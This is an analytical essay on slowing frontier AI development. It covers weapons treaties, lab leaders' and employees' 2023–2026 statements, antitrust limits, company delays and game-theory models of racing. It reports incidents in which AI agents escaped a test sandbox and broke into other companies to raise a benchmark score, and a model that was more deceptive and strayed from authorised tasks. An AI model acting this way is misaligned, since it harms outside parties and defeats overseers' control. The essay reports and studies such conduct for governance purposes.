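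Both treaties still had some effect. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and even the United States, which did not join, hardly used anti-personnel mines in the decades after 1991. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise settle the definition by vote, keep the weapons out of many smaller armies and make their use more disreputable.

The main objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that it would bind the wrong states. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. If they stayed out, the treaty would mostly restrain countries that were not leading the development of these weapons. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border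 Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. They had been willing to give up mines even though Russia had not, until they began to fear an invasion.

Autonomous drones may be harder to give up than mines. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack alone will still work. Treaty members could refuse to sell drone parts to non-members, as under the Montreal Protocol, but many of those parts are ordinary civilian goods.

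A third route is to negotiate in the General Assembly and adopt the result by vote. Governments did something similar in 2013, when the assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. China joined seven years later, which suggests that a major power may eventually accept rules that others made without its agreement. But Russia never signed, and the United States signed and then announced that it would not ratify. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could start such talks while the expert group continues its work, though Russia has told the other parties that discussing the issue in another forum would be counterproductive.

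## AI companies' calls to slow down, 2023–2026

Many of the warnings about frontier AI have come from the people who build it, including the heads of leading companies. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, by contrast, did not command the armies that wanted those weapons. Few of the earlier elites both saw the danger early and directly controlled the technology, as these AI developers did. Even so, more than three years passed between the developers' first joint statement of the danger and their first joint request for a way to slow down.

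### Three statements from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but hardly any leaders of AI companies did apart from Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The letter also gave laboratories that wanted to comply no way to tell whether a half-trained system was already more powerful than GPT-4.

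Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed. The statement contained no restrictions, so signing it didn't require them to change their plans. They kept racing even though each now knew that the others had publicly acknowledged the danger. Both games described earlier predict this outcome when no player can rely on the others' restraint.

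In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei defended the decision not to slow down in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is a developer's version of the Collingridge dilemma. Slowing down became useful only once models were capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from, and by then it was much more expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

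In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The organisers of the 2015 conference on gene editing had set almost the same two conditions, and neither group specified who would decide whether they had been met.

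### What the employees asked for in July 2026

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from inside AI companies. A week before its publication on 28 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

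The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting a common pace, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

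Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recorded 1,324 signatures on the letter. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but on the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained about the "doom" in rival laboratories' public statements. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask that compares the first day's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

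| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The low shares probably understate support, because senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff and the count covers only one day. Some signatories were also cautious about being identified, and 267 of the 1,134 in a copy of the list akrolsmir (2026) made that day had withheld their names.

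Signatories gave different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need ways to coordinate. He also wanted the companies to start designing these voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted to make sure that slowing down would be possible if necessary. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought it might become urgent to slow down together or even ban AI development indefinitely, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping at all. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted democratic processes to decide the pace and thought this would first require much better information from the companies.

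The letter's wording made this coalition possible. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, complained that "emerging risks" could refer either to current models breaking into other companies or to future ones replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the organisers were right to choose it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The ambiguity is acceptable in a request to build tools, but companies deciding when to use those tools will need to know which risks their rivals have in mind.

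The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects early criticism. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the company heads, "It is their company. They could just stop." Sinofsky is partly right, since OpenAI had just paused some of its own training without waiting for anyone. But a company that stopped for good would lose its influence over the technology, and its customers and researchers could move to a rival that had kept going, so stopping would not make the world much safer.

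### Amodei's plan and its reception

By September Amodei thought that preparing to slow down was no longer enough, and he gave two reasons in his essay. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of agents had worked together on crimes nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

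He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

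Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. This is stronger verification than testing a model shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. It also eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because an evaluator who works for no competitor can see a company's secrets without using them to overtake it, as long as the evaluator doesn't share them.

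Altman quickly agreed that the industry had to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so his endorsement may not have been entirely disinterested. Hassabis had already favoured having the ability to slow down, and wanted a body to review models before launch. The heads of the most important American AI laboratories had come closer to a common position than the physicists of 1939 ever did.

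The plan was much less developed on enforcement. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish what it finds, which may embarrass a company or worry its customers, but it cannot fine anyone. With the payoffs used earlier, 4 for cheating and 3 for restraint, an evaluator who catches every breach still deters none of them if the resulting embarrassment reduces the payoff for cheating by less than 1.

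### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, regardless of the competitors' motives. If the leading AI companies agreed to release only one new model a year, their customers would have less choice and might pay more, so a court could treat the agreement as a cartel even if the companies intended it as a safety measure.

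A safety argument might not help AI companies defend an agreement to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for slowing down is similar, because many of its supporters believe that competition makes AI companies take dangerous risks.

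The law leaves companies several other options. Any company can slow down on its own. Companies can jointly ask the government for regulation, as the July signatories did, even if the regulation would benefit them. They can often develop technical safety standards together, as long as they do not use the process to shut out rivals. A limit set by Congress would avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the law and would not need a deal with the others. CFC producers were in a similar position under the Montreal Protocol.

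The companies want an antitrust exemption for agreements that go further. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request a "ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership. Congress could limit the risk of abuse by allowing only agreements that officials supervise. It did something similar in the Defense Production Act, which the government used in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A general exemption would be harder to defend, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their models might also discuss prices or how to keep newcomers out, and outsiders would struggle to tell which conversations were about safety.

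Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement, but it does not justify inaction. Under it, a company can still give evaluators access, hold back an unsafe model or lobby for a law that would bind everyone.

### Who gains if the race slows down

Critics suspected the leading companies of trying to protect their position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open source, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and concentrating power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* claimed that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". In August David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants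 a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

Karpf makes a different criticism. He is willing to believe Amodei's concern is sincere, but does not think moral concern and commercial interest can ever align well enough for the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. An answer to Karpf has to be that the companies would accept rules written by somebody else, since he already agrees that regulation is needed.

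There is some evidence that Anthropic would. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. Amodei published a second essay in November, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He argued that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes even if it has complied with every regulation. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be more likely to ask for a single weak federal standard and immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic has also said that it never advocated banning open models.

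A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. American CFC producers also stood to gain from international limits, and the danger to the ozone layer was real. The details of a rule show more clearly whom it serves. Anthropic could easily afford expensive tests for every model, but they might ruin a start-up. The same tests would hardly affect start-ups if they applied only to the few most capable models. A limit on how fast the leading companies can advance might even help those behind them catch up.

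### The White House declines to set a pace

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. His administration had previously argued that international rules on AI would hold the United States back against China. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, where six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

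Amodei was more positive, saying that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If all six companies follow it, outsiders may learn more about what happens inside them. But the government did not set a speed or a penalty, so each company is still free to slow down but under pressure not to, as the July signatories said.

### What the companies did by themselves

In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive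 and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay freed staff to work on security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems.

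OpenAI gave up a release, and Anthropic delayed its next model in the same month as its initial public offering. These are small counterexamples to the idea that no company can slow down alone. Both companies also had commercial reasons for caution, since a model that deceives its users or attacks other companies is a bad product. The delays lasted weeks or months, and it is still unknown whether a company would hold back for a year while its competitors moved ahead. Anthropic's record is mixed, because in February 2026 it had dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally.

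Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure. Amodei replied that even a limited wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

Suppose a company needs 90 days to build a successor to its current model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. The build times would be 90 days, 45, 22.5 and so on, so the company could build any number of generations in less than 180 days. If it had to wait before using each new model, the time between generations could never be shorter than that wait.

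| Waiting period | Days from first to second successor | Days from fifth to sixth successor | Days until the sixth successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 3 | 177 |
| 14 days | 59 | 17 | 247 |
| 60 days | 105 | 63 | 477 |
| 90 days | 135 | 93 | 627 |

The 14-day wait lengthens the second step by less than a third but makes the sixth about six times as long. It would do little to slow a company that takes months to build each model, but would slow it a great deal if AI cut that time to a few days. The longer waits that Amodei recommended would slow development at both stages. The example exaggerates the effect, because a company can keep working with its older model while it waits. The company might also improve a model in many small steps and argue that none of them produced a new model.

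### No agreed measure of speed

A waiting period is useful as a shared measure because everyone can count days. Two companies could adopt the same wait even if they disagreed completely about how dangerous their models are. But they would need another measure to decide how long to wait, or when to slow down further. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that might not come.

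The two leading companies publish different figures on how much AI is speeding up their research. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) collects several of them.

| Measure | Reported figure | Weakness as a trigger for slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that its models write | Over 80%, from low single figures in early 2025 | Can't rise above 100%, even if progress keeps accelerating |
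| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by AI | 26% | Someone has to judge what counts as leading |
| Workdays done by AI agents per OpenAI researcher | Elevenfold increase in five months | Counts the work done, whatever it achieves |
| METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving on benchmarks | About twice the historical rate since October 2025 | Depends on which tests METR includes |

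The elevenfold increase in five months suggests an emergency, but the 26 percent figure suggests an early stage, so the two could justify different responses. Both figures may be accurate, since agents can do far more work without taking charge of much of it. A company that wanted to continue could therefore choose whichever measure looked least alarming. Uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation in a similar way in Barrett and Dannenberg's games.

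METR's estimate is the most useful of the four because it comes from outside Anthropic. METR published it in November, after the company agreed to an independent assessment, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, which until then had rested largely on the companies' own accounts. It does not mean that the September pledges failed, because most of the period METR studied came before them.

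The companies have also differed about when to act. When OpenAI endorsed the July letter, it said that the world would need to set a slower pace "at some point in the future". Amodei wrote in September that the time had come. Altman then agreed with him, but neither company has named a figure at which it would stop. Their agreement therefore leaves open what either would do if METR found next year that progress had doubled again.

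### Laws that could bind every company

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five parts. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. The law would make Anthropic's voluntary commitments binding on both Anthropic and its American competitors.

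Members of Congress have proposed several laws of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, comes closest to Amodei's plan because it would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Karpf's objection about penalties would not apply to evaluators backed by a regulator. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning.

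None of these proposals had become law by early December. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the proposals' chances. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

The US government restricted model releases in mid-2026, which shows that a state could already halt a release without a treaty or an agreed theory of the danger. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that restraint has to wait for new institutions. If an American elite persuades its government to adopt a rule, the government can enforce it on every company in the country, including those that never signed an agreement.

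But Amodei is mainly worried about what happens before a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. Controlling only releases would prevent neither, and if releases were banned, companies might keep their best models for their own research. To prevent this, regulators would need access to the laboratories, which the evaluators are now beginning to get at Anthropic. They would not have that access to laboratories abroad.

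## Game-theory models of whether rival AI developers will slow down

Without a law or penalties, an AI company will keep to a slower pace only if it expects to do better that way than by racing. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this choice. Nobody can yet measure most of the quantities in these models, so the models cannot forecast what real companies will do, but they can show what would have to be true for a slowdown to last.

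### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

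Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 know nothing about either team's capability. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and winning is worth *s* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* is one half, so the teams accept a 50 percent chance of disaster.

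The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams that know different amounts about each other.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when the teams know least about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts its safety when it sees another strong team close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking (third row).

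More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the second row rises from zero to 60 percent when no team knows its own or any other team's capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more companies also shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, the companies in the model race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

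### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states. A state that leads by *k* points wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*mk*</sup>), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20.

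When states learn about their rivals' positions, those that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the main numerical example, which has high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At lower values, cutting safety improves the odds so little that even evenly matched states are reluctant to do it.

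Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. If the Soviet government had credibly revealed its true numbers, the Americans might have been less alarmed. But the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly demonstrated real ability and made the United States speed up its own space programme. These examples make both mechanisms plausible but are too few to show which is more common.

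They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This result is relevant to AI because an AI model can do damage before anyone has won the race.

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. Neither side can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and then decide what to do next, so the models can't show whether a mutual slowdown would last.

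### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange as evidence that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. If both men meant what they said, their companies are in an assurance game.

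In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, later modelled how companies might slow down without a government. They start with two companies that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), change speed at any time, and see each other's progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. The threshold represents how advanced an AI model can be without being dangerous, given the current state of safety research and institutions.

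No disaster can occur while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced company passes it, a disaster may occur at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which this risk accumulates. A company's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress reduces them at a smaller rate β. The companies discount future profits at a rate *r*.

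Suppose *r* is 0.10 a year, α − β is 0.05 and *g* is 0.5. The companies start level at the threshold, and the hazard, λ, is the same however far they go beyond it. If both pace themselves to stay at the threshold, their profits grow at half of 5 percent, or 2.5 percent a year, and each company is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at 5 percent a year but may end at any time, so each company is worth 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.05) times its current annual profit. The two values are equal when λ is 0.025, so if the hazard is higher than 2.5 percent a year, both companies are better off if both pace themselves than if both race.

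This compares only joint outcomes, and each company makes its own decision. To find out which outcomes can last, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither company could gain by changing its strategy while the other kept to its own. With a constant hazard, they find three possibilities:

- **Only racing:** if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both companies racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing from the threshold is not.
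- **Either outcome:** if λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **Only pacing:** if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is 2.5 percent, the same as in the comparison of joint outcomes. Below that, a company does better by leaving a joint slowdown, whatever its rival does.

The upper limit is higher because a company gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Suppose a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. The rival's progress will reduce the leader's profits whether or not the leader slows down, so by slowing down the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α a year in growth. If the rival slowed down too, the leader would give up only (1 − *g*)(α − β). The leader therefore slows down alone only if the danger it avoids is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

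The upper limit depends on α itself, so the table gives two cases with the same difference between α and β. Rivalry is fiercer in the second case, where each company's progress harms the other more.

| Hazard a year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium if α = 0.08 and β = 0.03 | Equilibrium if α = 0.15 and β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing | Racing |
| 3% | 12.5 | 13.3 | Either | Either |
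| 5% | 10.0 | 13.3 | Pacing | Either |
| 10% | 6.7 | 13.3 | Pacing | Pacing |

At a hazard of 5 percent, a race makes both companies worse off by the same amount in either case. But when rivalry is fiercer, the race can continue because neither company can end it by slowing down alone.

The companies in the model care only about their own profits, and at a hazard of 2 percent a year they would race, even though a disaster would be about 45 percent likely within 30 years. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research would help sustain it too. If *g* were 0.8, the lower limit would fall from 2.5 to 1 percent.

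Companies can also wait too long to slow down. Suppose they are level but already above the threshold, with a hazard of 5 percent a year. They would have to pause until safety caught up, and would remain in danger during the pause. According to Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pausing is better for them than racing only if the pause lasts less than about 4.6 years.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

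Rivals may not learn that a company has sped up until it releases a new model. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by hiding each company's progress for a fixed time. A company that cheats can build a lead during that time, and it keeps the lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

In the example with fiercer rivalry, at a hazard of 2.6 percent a year, joint pacing can last only if cheating is detected within about three months. That limit rises to about 16 months at 3 percent and about eight years at 5 percent. Above 7.5 percent, joint pacing can last however long detection takes, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could speed up detection. A related model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), covers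 secret advances during a verified pause between countries.

But when progress is hidden, pacing is never the only possible result. Both companies racing is also an equilibrium for any delay and any hazard, in the basic sense that neither gains by changing its plan. If a company is level with a rival that is certain to race, slowing down reduces its profits without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on the more advanced model.

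Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can even make restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a company that stops can never restart, its rival finds out after a random delay, and each suspects that the other may never stop. In one example, racing would bring disaster within a year on average, but each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop.

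If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, it is an equilibrium for both companies to stop immediately, since waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If the news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for the other to stop, so neither does. If it takes less than about 0.6 years, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even though a large one would help, but this pattern occurs only at intermediate levels of trust.

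### How much of the race is about winning

Companies may also race because the first to reach a milestone could win most of the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race such a prize could explain. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate the engineering of new models and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, a company that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

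Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan treats these figures as illustrative and also tries a 25 percent chance.

Under a common rule that maximised their combined value, the companies would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. They would accept another month's delay if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 percent, enough to offset what they lose by waiting. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, because the rest falls on its two rivals, so it would require a reduction of 0.75 percent. The chance of winning the prize raises the required reduction to about 8.3 percent.

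Gan then removes each cause of the race separately. Without the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies instead count the danger to one another, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger.

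| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance under a common rule | Share of the gap due to the prize, if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 4% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

On average, the prize is a larger cause than disregard for the other companies if racing is very dangerous, but a smaller one if the danger is lower. These percentages are not measurements of the real industry. Gan set the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, as in the scenario, and this partly explains the prize's large role. The companies in the model do not consider harm to the public.

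In the model, if only one of the three companies slowed to the common rule's pace, the others would slow down somewhat too, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. But by Gan's formula, the careful company's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred.

In this model, the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits might still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety research. If every company raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. The companies would also race faster, which would cancel part of the benefit.

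### Why the models disagree about transparency

Armstrong and colleagues warn that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, it is better to reveal capabilities. In the first model, teams learn how close their rivals are and then choose their safety level once, so the information can only change how hard they compete. In the second, companies can keep adjusting their speed, so each can hold back for as long as it sees the other doing the same.

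Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each discovery would also make every company's models more dangerous, so each company would have to take the whole danger into account. In the model, this slows the companies to the pace of the common rule. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

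The kind of information therefore matters as much as the amount. But even if evaluators reported only whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace, some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe would remain, because companies that knew they were all at the same limit would also know they were close together.

Each model leaves out something that could change its conclusions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cannot make agreements or decide for themselves what to reveal. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at a fixed speed however much companies spend on it, and that the two companies in their model earn profits in the same way. In Gan's model, companies choose one level of research for the whole race, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks a promise, and they face no foreign competitors.

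### What companies could do without an institution

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that care only about profit can keep to a safe pace for as long as they survive, even though the only penalty for racing is that the rival may race too. Their restraint is self-enforcing and requires no signed agreement, which counts against the view that restraint always requires an authority to enforce it.

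But the companies in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is, agree on how dangerous it is to cross it, and see each other's progress immediately or after a known delay. This gives them common knowledge of the danger, a shared measure and a form of verification, so they lack only outside enforcement. Real companies lack much of this and have not agreed on any such threshold. Uncertainty about a threshold undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

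Even with all this information, companies in the middle range may keep racing. Both would prefer to pace, but nothing in the model moves them from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one. They would have to change their expectations together, and public commitments like those of September 2026 might help them do so.

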